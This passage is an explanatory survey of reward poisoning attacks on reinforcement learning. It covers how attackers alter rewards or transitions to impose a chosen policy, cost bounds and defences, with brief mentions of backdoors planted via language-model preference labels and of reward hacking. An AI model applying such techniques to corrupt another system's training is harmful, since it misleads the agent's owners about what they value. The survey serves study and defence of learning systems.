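# Reward poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning

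## What a reward poisoning attack is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Companies use such methods to pick news articles and advertisements, control machines and train language models. In a reward poisoning attack, someone changes these scores, called rewards, so that the agent learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. The attacker does not alter the program itself, which still works as its designers intended.

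### A two-state example

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with two states, A and B. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state. It gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of landing in each next state together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of an environment. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and the best policy here is always to stay.

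The agent compares immediate and later rewards using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action once and acts optimally afterwards. Staying in A has a Q-value of 10. Moving earns nothing on the first step and then the same rewards one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

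An agent that does not know these values has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action just taken, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Everything the agent learns about good and bad comes from r.

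In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker who intercepts the environment's reward r and passes on r + δ, which the agent uses in its update. In the two-state example, let δ be −1 whenever the agent stays and +1 whenever it moves. The agent now receives a reward of 0 for staying and 1 for moving, so the Q-values swap, becoming 10 for moving and 9 for staying. The agent then moves back and forth between A and B forever. Its Q-table shows an expected return of 10, but its true return is 0. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, base their treatment on this gap, since the agent can only optimise the poisoned rewards but its performance is measured by the true ones.

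### Choices that fix a threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Any result about reward poisoning holds only under a particular threat model, and papers that look alike often use quite different ones.

The attacker may be able to change more than rewards. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) also let the attacker change the transition probabilities, which is more natural in problems like inventory management, where supply and demand determine the transitions. Attacks of either kind are called environment poisoning. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) give the example of a recommender system in which the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and the click is the reward. An attacker could poison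 the reward by faking or hiding a click, the state by raising a teenager's recorded age, or the action by adding an item to the list of recommendations.

Attacks also differ in the kind of agent they target. A planning agent receives a complete description of the environment, including the corrupted rewards, and computes the best policy for it. A batch learner must first estimate the environment from a stored dataset of past steps. An online learner acts and learns at the same time, so the attacker must choose each δ as each step happens. The stored dataset is easier to attack, as Zhang and colleagues note, because the attacker sees all of it at once. Against an online learner, the attacker must plan without seeing future data, and each change to the policy alters what that data will be.

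*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) distinguishes four levels of attacker knowledge. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities and the true cost of every action in every state. A peer sees only what the agent sees, an ignorant attacker sees only past cost signals, and a blind one sees nothing. Most other papers distinguish white-box from black-box attacks, but they define the terms differently. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attacker knows both the environment and the agent's current Q-table, while Sun and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the learner but not the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm.

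Attackers prefer small changes because large ones are easier to notice, but "small" depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues' dataset for the two-state example has four records, and the attack changes the reward in each by 1. The largest single change is 1, the sum of the changes is 4, and the Euclidean length of the change, which they minimise, is 2. The largest change is a suitable measure for a victim that plans. For an online learner, the sum over time is more informative, since the attacker may have to keep altering rewards. Sun and colleagues instead limit both how many training rounds the attacker may alter and how much it may change in each.

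Besides low cost, stealth can mean consistency. Huang and Zhu call an attack stealthy if the same action in the same state always draws the same false number. Such an attack is fixed, meaning that δ depends only on the current state, action and next state. In an adaptive attack, δ also depends on what the agent has learned so far.

The attacker may want the agent to learn a particular target policy, written π†, or may just want it to perform badly. Sun and colleagues argue that making it perform badly is usually harder, because an attacker who does not know the environment must first find the worst behaviour, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and then lead the agent to it.

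### Neighbouring ideas

Much of the earlier security research on reinforcement learning concerned test-time attacks, which don't change the agent's policy. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that has finished learning the video game Pong. An attacker alters a few pixels, so the agent mistakes the state it is in and applies its policy to the wrong state. When the pixels are restored, the agent plays well again. Reward poisoning changes the policy itself, so the damage remains after the attacker leaves unless the agent goes on to train on clean rewards.

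Reward shaping is closer to poisoning because it changes rewards during training. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number φ(s), called a potential, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to every reward. This lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, φ(s), which preserves their order. Ma and colleagues tried it on the two-state example with a potential of 10 in both states. Staying then gives a reward of 0 and moving gives −1, so staying remains the better action, and the computation converges after one round. Shaping also changed all four rewards by exactly 1, so the two interventions are the same size by any of the usual measures, but poisoning flips the policy because it pushes the rewards for actions in the same state in different directions.

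Reward hacking involves no attacker. The agent scores well on a badly designed reward without doing what the designers meant. Huang and Zhu similarly distinguish attacks from cases where sensor errors or software bugs corrupt rewards by accident. The outcome may look the same, a high score and bad behaviour, but only an attacker chooses how to corrupt the reward so as to reach a goal with little effort.

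Backdoors differ in their result, though not necessarily in their method. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can plant one by corrupting rewards, the preference labels used to train language models, or other training data. Formally, if the trigger counts as part of the state, a backdoor is a target policy that departs from normal behaviour in the states that contain the trigger. The distinction still matters in practice because ordinary testing may never reach those states.

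### Insincere users and the case of Tay

Zhang and colleagues open with a hypothetical chatbot that learns from the mood of users' replies. When the chatbot compliments a benign user, the user says thank you, and the system scores the reply as a positive reward. A hostile user can pretend to be angry instead, so the system scores the compliment as a mistake. The attacker doesn't need to break into the software, which correctly measures what the user typed. Huang and Zhu describe the same kind of attack on a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal corrupts the reward without touching the reward code.

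Both cases fit the definition if r means the reward an honest signal would have produced. A user who is really angry is then giving feedback, while one who pretends to be angry in order to retrain the bot is attacking it, even if they send the same text. The usual threat model fits less well, because an insincere user controls one conversation among many and cannot see the agent's Q-table.

Zhang and colleagues give Tay as their real-world example. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist and misogynistic messages. Zhang and colleagues cite Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), a study of how users talked about Tay. Neff and Nagy say they do not aim to explain Tay's inner workings. They describe software that searches stored conversations and ranks possible replies, and they mention a feature that let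 users make Tay repeat things, but they do not describe a reward signal.

Sources disagree on whether Tay learned the offensive material. According to *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), Microsoft called the bot "a machine learning project" and spoke of its responses "as it learns". Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who examined the public record on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), blamed a "repeat after me" command that made Tay echo whatever followed. Thomas first wrote that the echoed text then entered Tay's language system, but withdrew this claim after finding no sign of it. He also posted a counterexample to his explanation, an offensive reply that no such command had prompted. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* cites Thomas's work as proof, but it is an outsider's reconstruction, made without access to the code, and can't settle the question.

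On either account, Tay is a poor example of reward poisoning, because users either poisoned the text it learned from or had it repeat their words, which required no learning. Zhang and colleagues name no other incident, and the other examples in this early literature (spoofed drones, fake clicks, rigged clinical trials) are hypothetical. They show where an attacker could interfere, but not that anyone has retrained an agent this way.

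### From teaching to attacking

The mathematics of reward poisoning was first developed for benevolent purposes. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied how a teacher with gold stars, or a shop with discounts, could induce someone to behave differently. Their agent has its own reward R, the interested party adds an incentive Δ, and the agent plans on R + Δ, which is the same sum as r + δ. The incentives could not be negative and had to stay within a spending limit, but neither condition separates a teacher from an attacker, who may also have a budget. The equations don't capture the difference, which is that a child who earns a gold star really gets it, so the star is part of what the child's choice is worth, while a poisoned reward is a false report about what the agent's owner values.

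Choosing the best behaviour to induce on a limited budget is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Inducing one policy fixed in advance is far easier. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) reduced this problem to a linear program when the agent's rewards are known. Most of the later attack literature also uses a fixed target.

Research on hostile reward changes began with bandits, problems that have a single state and a set of options, or arms, of which the agent tries one per round. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) puts an attacker between the world and the learner. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make that arm look worse than the target. The learner soon picks the other arms only rarely, so the attacker intervenes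 less and less often. As the number of rounds T grows, the share of rounds in which the learner picks another arm approaches zero, and the total change to the rewards grows only like the logarithm of T. Raising the target's own reward would be less efficient, because the attacker would have to change the reward in nearly every round.

Jun and colleagues proved this for two common algorithms, without assuming that the attacker knows the arms' true averages. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extended the approach to any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best choice shrinks to zero. The total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows more slowly than T. The learner's efficiency at abandoning bad options helps the attacker by keeping that total small.

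Huang and Zhu moved to problems with many states, where the learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. They proved that Q-learning still converges when the falsification is bounded and fixed. However, it converges to the correct answer for the false costs, so convergence is no evidence that the data is clean. They also gave conditions under which an attacker who can falsify costs in only some of the states can still impose any policy.

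For stored datasets, Ma and colleagues showed that some change of rewards will produce any target policy whatever. The argument is short. In a given environment every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected best Q-value in the next state)

The attacker can choose a table of action values in which the target action has the highest value in every state by some margin ε, then compute the rewards that produce it. Finding the smallest such change to the rewards is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves exactly. In a simulated maze, the attack sent the agent down a different route by changing the rewards by a Euclidean length of 2.64, compared with a length of 21.61 for the original rewards. In a second experiment, the attack made a vehicle controller trained on 400 records drive to a spot the attacker had picked. The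 change had a length of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

Those ratios depend on what the attacker wants the agent to do. For problems with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues bounded the size of the required change to the rewards from above and below by multiples of the amount by which the target action falls short of the best one, plus the margin. Making an agent take a detour that is nearly as good as the best route therefore requires smaller changes than making it behave very badly. Their attacker also has the whole dataset and knows how the learner will process it. The two founding papers of 2020, by Rakhsha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, studied the harder problem of steering an agent while it is still learning.

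## How an attacker makes an agent learn a chosen policy

Rakhsha and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the reward function closest to the true rewards among those that make the target policy π† best. They solve it first for an agent that plans from a full description of the environment, then adapt the solution to an agent that is still learning.

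### The smallest change to the rewards

The agents in this work maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted total. For a policy π, this average is

ρ(π) = Σ μ(s) · R(s, π(s))

The sum runs over all states, and μ(s) is the fraction of time an agent following π spends in state s. The attacker needs rewards under which ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π, where ε is the margin.

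Taken literally, this requires one constraint for every rival policy, or about 10³⁰ constraints with two actions and 100 states. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the neighbours of π†, the 100 policies that differ from it in exactly one state. If a policy is not the best, changing its action in some single state will improve it, so a policy that beats all its neighbours must be the best. If π† beats every neighbour by the required margin, it also beats every other policy by at least that margin. Suppose the rival closest to π† in score differed from it in two or more states. Switching one of these states back to the target action would give a rival with an even closer score, so the closest rival must be a neighbour.

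Poisoning the rewards doesn't change which states the agent visits under a given policy, so the attacker can compute μ for every neighbour in advance. The constraints are then linear in the rewards, and the attacker's problem is a convex program, like the one Ma and colleagues use for stored datasets. Rakhsha and colleagues' solver took about 0.01 seconds with four states and 0.8 seconds with 100. A solution always exists if the attacker can set rewards to any value.

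In an example environment with two states, the next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the agent does, so the agent spends half its time in each state under every policy. In state 1, the target action gives a reward of 0.2 and the other action gives 1. In state 2, both actions give 0.5. The margin is 0.1.

The target policy π† earns (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 per step. The neighbour that switches actions in state 1 earns (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. To put π† ahead by 0.1, the attacker has to lower this neighbour's average by 0.5. The neighbour is in state 1 only half the time, so the attacker has to take 1.0 off the reward for the other action there. The neighbour that switches actions in state 2 earns the same as π†, so the attacker only has to create the margin, by taking 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 off the reward for the other action in that state.

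Rakhsha and colleagues call this required reduction χ. For a non-target action a in state s,

χ(s, a) = [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s)

or zero if that is negative. The neighbour is the policy that takes a in s, and μ(s) is the share of time it spends there. Subtracting χ from the non-target rewards is the cheapest attack that leaves the rewards for target actions alone.

If the attacker may also raise the rewards for target actions, it can split each change between the two actions:

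| State and action | True reward | Lowering non-target rewards only | Splitting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, target | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| State 1, other | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 2, target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| State 2, other | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Largest single change | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of changes | | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Splitting halves the largest change but doesn't affect the sum. No attack can get the largest change below 0.5 here, because of a general pair of bounds:

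(c/2) · (largest χ) ≤ cost of the cheapest attack ≤ size of χ

The upper bound measures the size of χ in the same way as the cost, for instance by its largest entry. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. In the example, these probabilities are all identical, so c = 1 and the lower bound is 0.5. The bounds are usually looser. Rakhsha and colleagues ran their simulations on a chain of four states, where an action moves the agent left or right as intended 90% of the time and to a random state otherwise. In this chain, c = 0.1, so the upper bound on the largest change is 20 times the lower bound.

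### Attacking an agent while it learns

An online attacker's total change grows every time it alters a reward, which reverses the ranking of the two attacks in the table. If it only lowers non-target rewards, it changes nothing when the agent takes the target action. If it splits the change between target and non-target actions, it alters the reward by 0.5 on every visit to state 1 and by 0.1 on every visit to state 2, whichever action the agent takes. That averages 0.3 per step for as long as the attack lasts, even if the agent always follows π†.

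The attack that changes rewards less overall works because the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its regret, the total shortfall against the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps T. Under the poisoned rewards, the best policy is π†, and each non-target action in the example earns 0.2 less than the target action, so the agent can't take many non-target actions without accumulating high regret. In the example, Rakhsha and colleagues' general bound on the expected number of non-target steps is 5 × (expected regret) + 1.5.

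Suppose the agent's expected regret after T steps is the square root of T, which is 1,000 after a million steps. It then takes about 5,000 non-target actions on average. The attacker changes the reward by at most 1.0 for each, so the expected total change is at most about 5,000, or 0.005 per step. Splitting the change would bring the total to about 300,000. As T grows, the average change per step in the smaller attack shrinks to zero. This holds for any learner whose regret grows slowly.

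Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on the four-state chain with UCRL, an algorithm that acts on the most optimistic estimate of the environment that its data allow. The target policy was to go right in every state, and the margin was 0.1. Over 20 runs, the attack that changed only non-target rewards made the agent follow the target policy, while the average change to the rewards per step fell towards zero. The solution to the unrestricted program needs smaller changes against a planning agent, but here its total change to the rewards grew in proportion to time.

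### Poisoning transitions instead

An attacker who changes the transition probabilities instead of the rewards faces a harder problem. The shares of time μ now depend on the attacker's choices, so the constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown shares. The program is no longer convex, and Rakhsha and colleagues solve it only approximately. Their solution took 157 seconds with 100 states, compared with less than a second when changing rewards.

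An attack that changes transitions may also have no solution. If every action gives the same reward everywhere, no change of transitions can make one policy better than another. This kind of attack is also impossible in the two-state example. The target policy never earns more than 0.5 on any step, and the neighbour that switches in state 1 never earns less than 0.5, so the target policy can't earn more than that neighbour wherever the attacker sends the agent. On the four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues could force the target policy at every margin they tried, from 0 to 1, by changing rewards, but changing transitions failed at margins above 0.85.

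The problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the transitions of target actions unchanged. The attacker can then make a non-target action more likely to lead to the state with the lowest value under π†, which reduces the future reward that follows the action. This works only if the loss in future reward exceeds the gain in immediate reward. When it does, the no-regret argument applies as before, and the average cost shrinks to zero.

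*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the paper, combines changes to rewards and transitions, and shows that a joint attack can succeed with smaller changes overall than either alone. It also covers agents that maximise discounted rewards, including Q-learning agents. More recent work targets agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and lets the agent plan ahead. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker corrupts the recorded transitions used to train that network. The victim is TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans in a compressed representation of the state, so the attack computes its false next states in that representation too.

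### Steering the agent to where it must learn

The fixed attacks above change what the agent learns about a state it visits, but they don't lead it to that state. An agent that explores by occasional random actions may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states before it has tried every action in every state. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack addresses this by using the agent's current Q-table to lead it to the states that matter.

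The attacker ranks the target states, where it wants to control the agent's action, by their distance from the start, and begins with the farthest. It first rewards the agent for moving towards that state and then for taking the target action there. It then does the same for the second-farthest state, while preserving what the agent learned for the first. At each step, it changes the reward just enough for a single Q-learning update to raise the desired action's value above the others, or lower an undesired action's value below the desired one's. These changes must be larger when the learning rate α is low. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used α = 0.9, a high value that makes the attack easier.

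They prove that the number of steps needed grows polynomially with the number of states if the attacker can make changes as large as the method requires and there are few target states. The second condition comes from a factor in the bound, (number of actions ÷ exploration rate)ᵏ, where k is the number of target states. This factor arises because states the agent has already learned may lie across its path, and it can then get past them only by exploring at random. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the factor is 20 for one target state and 8,000 for three. The bound stays polynomial only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.

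Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference on a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants the agent to go left in the leftmost state, where it runs into a wall. They counted how many of the first 100,000 steps the agent's Q-table disagreed with the target policy, which measures the attack's speed, not how much the attacker changed the rewards. The average over 1,000 runs was about 9,430 steps under a fixed attack that could change each reward by up to 0.2, and 30.4 steps under the Fast Adaptive Attack.

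These two figures exaggerate the value of adapting, because the adaptive attack had a larger limit and could change each reward by up to 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal. The larger limit explains only part of the difference, however. When Zhang and colleagues used a deep reinforcement learning algorithm to search for the best fixed attack at each limit, raising the limit helped only a little. The best adaptive attack at a limit of 1 took 13 steps. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. Adapting to the agent therefore helps when the attacker can make changes large enough to redirect it at will.

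With a limit of 2, the time that the best fixed attack needed grew roughly exponentially as the chain grew from 3 to 12 states, while the time for the adaptive attacks grew linearly. On a 10 × 10 grid, the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 steps to teach the harder of two target policies, and a version improved by the search algorithm took about 500. The search algorithm on its own never taught the agent all the target actions in any of the four settings tested, apparently because it didn't find all the target states.

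### What ignorance costs the attacker

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents U2, an attack for cases where the attacker knows neither the learner nor the environment. The paper gives the example of someone who posts fake reviews on a shopping site without knowing the market or the ranking algorithm. U2 targets a series of agents that learn the same task one after another, and the attacker uses the first few to gather information.

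For these early agents, U2 replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. All actions are then equally good, but the agent can find this out only by trying them all. An agent with a performance guarantee can't neglect any action, because it would then do badly in a nearly identical environment where that action had a higher average reward. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions and rules out environments that are inconsistent with them.

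The attacker stops exploring when its remaining uncertainty about the environment adds no more than a chosen amount m to the penalty for any action. For all later agents, it leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and penalises every other action enough to enforce the target policy π† in every environment it hasn't ruled out.

Compared with an attacker who knows the environment, U2 adds the coin flips and changes the reward for each non-target action by up to m more. The number of agents used for exploration grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the average attack cost still falls to zero as the number of agents and the length of training grow. But halving m roughly quadruples the bound on how many agents the attacker must use for exploration, and those agents learn from pure noise, which their owners might well notice. The result is theoretical, and no experiments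 test how many agents an attack would need in practice.

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, object that it is difficult to decide when to switch from exploring to attacking. Their attacker does both at once, adjusting its false rewards slightly after each batch of data. It also replaces some reported next states with others that the same action could have produced. In a simulated maze, a Q-learning agent learned to go down at a junction where it should have gone right, with exactly the margin the attacker had set. But the test was easy because every round gave the agent one transition for every state and action, so it never had to explore. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the method always converges.

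### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

U2 and the convex program both rely on a finite list of states. A simulated robot has infinitely many states, and the neural networks that control it have no comparable regret guarantee. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) therefore tried simpler rules that require no knowledge of the environment or the algorithm, in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They aimed to make the agent perform badly, and they state that their attacks can't induce a target policy.

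Both main attacks start from a randomly generated policy. Action evasion penalises the agent for acting as that policy would, in the hope of ruling out some action the agent needs. Action inducing penalises the agent for acting differently, which pushes it towards the randomly generated policy. In either case, if the agent soon learns to avoid the penalties, the attacker has to intervene in only a few steps. The baseline attack changes rewards at random times.

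The experiments covered eight environments and six learning algorithms. The results below are for TD3, a widely used algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each figure is the score of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, the average score was 3,502.

| Share of steps corrupted | Random times | Action evasion | Action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|
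| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

Corrupting 1% of the steps was enough to ruin the agent, but each corruption changed the reward by 25, while the difference between the best and worst possible scores on Hopper is about 4 per step. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. With another algorithm, SAC, the action evasion attack left an average score of 2,220 when it corrupted 1% of steps, with wide variation between runs, and 55 when it corrupted 2%. On a simulated lunar lander, one of the algorithms largely withstood the attacks.

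In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) went on to make agents learn chosen policies. Their attack subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target action, so it leaves the reward unchanged when the two match. They call it an "adaptive target attack", but it is a fixed attack in the sense used above, because the penalty does not depend on what the agent has learned.

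The attack was tested on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, and on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Each change to the reward was capped at 3 for MountainCar and 50 for HalfCheetah, several times the typical range of rewards per step. The target policies ranged from random to expert behaviour. The agents' actions stayed close to the target for most of training when the penalty was large enough, but when it was too small, they sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack.

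A rival attack on MountainCar also raised the reward for target actions. It used some of its budget at every step, as splitting the change does in the two-state example, so under a fixed total budget it ran out early. The agent was still trying different actions at that point, and the true rewards it received contradicted what it had learned. Xu and Singh's attack worked better even when its budget was slightly too small, because by the time it ran out, the agent had mostly stopped trying the actions whose true rewards would have corrected it.

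Later work has extended these methods to other kinds of learner. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Policy Contrast Attack, a black-box attack on deep learners that train from stored data. It also covers an attack on teams of agents, in which the attacker changes the rewards in a shared dataset so that each agent's best choice is to follow the target policy, whatever the others do.

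In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) again leave the target actions' rewards unchanged, but in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features and the number of states can be infinite. They again find the attack by solving a convex program, and they prove that the total attack cost grows more slowly than the number of training episodes whenever the program yields a positive margin. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate it and then solve the same program, although the evidence for this version is experimental. Because actions share features in a linear MDP, lowering the reward for one action may also lower it for the target action. The attacker may then be unable to make the target policy best without altering rewards at every step.

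## When poisoning fails, and how a learner can defend itself

Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can make any policy look best by changing the rewards. Later papers prove that some policies are beyond an attacker's reach. Both results hold because they concern different attackers. Ma and colleagues' attacker can change the reward for each action in each state separately, and by any amount. An attacker may fail if each change is capped, if the false rewards must stay within a fixed range, or if the agent's model ties the rewards for different actions together.

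### Caps on each change

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. If the attacker raises every reward by Δ, the agent expects an extra Δ on this step, γΔ on the next, γ²Δ on the one after, and so on, for a total of Δ/(1 − γ). No other attack within the cap can push a Q-value higher in the long run, because a smaller reward never leads to a larger estimate in Q-learning. By the same argument, lowering every reward by Δ pushes Q-values as low as they can go, so every estimate ends up within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value.

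To make a worse action look better than the best one, the attacker has to close the gap between their Q-values. At most, it can lower one by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other by as much. It therefore fails if

Δ < (1 − γ)/2 × gap

If this holds for the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent eventually learns the true best policy whatever the attacker does. If it holds only for the largest gap the attacker needs to close, the attacker still can't impose the whole target policy, but the agent may not learn the best policy either.

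Zhang and colleagues also give a cap above which an attack always works. Their attacker raises the Q-values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of the other actions by the same amount. Each reward has to account for the change in its own Q-value plus the discounted change in the value of the next state. That comes to at most Δ/(1 + γ) + γΔ/(1 + γ) = Δ, which is within the cap. The attack succeeds if

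Δ > (1 + γ)/2 × gap

where the gap is the largest one the attacker needs to close. On the five-state chain, γ is 0.9 and the gap in the leftmost state is about 0.1385. Failure is certain below 0.0069 and success is guaranteed above 0.132. When both formulas use the same gap, the upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, which is 19 times here and would be 199 times with γ = 0.99.

The true threshold can be far from both. In the example where the agent stays in A or B or moves between them, the gap is 1, so the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. But a fixed attack works once the cap exceeds 0.5, because it can then lower the reward for staying to just below 0.5 and raise the reward for moving to just above it. The lower threshold is far below 0.5 because it allows for an attacker who makes everything after one action look as bad as possible and everything after the other look as good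 as possible. This is hard to do when both actions lead back to the same two states.

Zhang and colleagues' attacks on the chain succeeded with a cap of 0.1, which is in the undecided range. But their agent used a constant learning rate of 0.9, while the theorems require one that shrinks over time. The experiments therefore don't show that 0.1 is enough against an agent whose estimates converge.

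The lower threshold suggests defending a learner by designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gap ten times larger, but this only helps if the attacker's cap doesn't scale up too.

### Rewards with a floor and a ceiling

Some reward signals have a fixed range, such as a rating from one to five stars. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards between 0 and 1 and require the false rewards to stay in that range. They also require the attacker to leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, as happens in the attacks that mislead no-regret learners with little tampering.

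Under these rules, reward poisoning cannot always force the target policy. One example is an environment with two states and episodes of two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, while switching states earns 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, but no reward poisoning can force it to.

From state 1, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the agent instead switches to state 2 on the first step and stays there on the second, it earns at least 0.6, because the attacker can't cut the reward for switching below 0 or change the 0.6 for staying in state 2. If rewards could be negative, a reward of −0.2 for switching would lower this total to 0.4, and the attack would work.

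The result depends as much on the ban on changing target rewards as on the floor. Raising the reward for staying in state 1 to 0.35 would put the target policy ahead, by 0.7 to 0.6, but the attacker would have to make that change in every episode that starts there. If every episode started in state 1, the attacker could instead succeed by lowering the reward for staying in state 2 to 0.4. It would seldom have to make this change because the agent would seldom go to state 2.

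Controlling the agent's actions without changing rewards doesn't work either. If the attacker turns every attempt to switch into staying, the agent earns 0.5 whether it tries to switch or not, so the target policy is never strictly better. Changing both actions and rewards does work. Whenever the agent picks a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent ends up in the same state as if it had picked the target action, but with less reward. Rangi and colleagues prove that this can force any target policy, even if the attacker knows nothing about the environment. If the agent's regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, so does the total attack cost, up to logarithmic factors.

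### Actions that share features

The limits so far come from restrictions on the attacker, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for protection in the environment itself. They call an environment intrinsically robust against a target policy if no attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T can force that policy, even on a standard learner with no defence.

In their linear MDPs, the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its d features. The agent fits a linear model to the rewards it receives, so the attacker can only succeed by making it learn different weights. The test searches for the weights that give the largest possible margin ε, under three constraints:

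1. In every state the target policy visits, the Q-value of the target action must beat that of every other action by at least ε.
2. In those states, the reward for the target action must stay the same, so that the attacker pays nothing when the agent obeys.
3. The Euclidean length of the list of weights must be at most √d, the usual limit in a linear MDP.

This is the convex program behind their attack. The attack works with little poisoning if the largest margin, ε*, is positive. If ε* is zero or negative, at least one standard no-regret learner withstands every attack that uses little poisoning. In Rangi and colleagues' example, ε* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

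Shared features can protect an agent. Suppose a state has three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and, for the target action, (½, ½). If the weights are 1 and 0.2, the first two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.2, and the target has a reward of 0.6. Whatever weights the attacker chooses, the target's reward is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. At best, the attacker can make all three rewards equal, which gives ε* = 0. If the target's features were (0.7, 0.7) instead, its reward would be 0.84. The attacker could then set both weights to 0.6, which keeps the target's reward at 0.84 and makes the other two rewards 0.6. This obstacle never arises with an ordinary table of rewards, because every action in every state has its own feature.

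This result applies to one target policy at a time. An attacker who can't force a particular policy may be able to force one close to it, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to search a set of similar targets.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks: HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The attacker wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the wrong hill and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. These tasks aren't linear, so a neural network first learned features that made them approximately linear. The network learned different features on each run, and the same task could be classified as vulnerable on one run and robust on another. The researchers collected 100 learned representations classified as vulnerable and 100 classified as robust, then attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the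 attacker's changes tapered off and whether the agent adopted the target behaviour.

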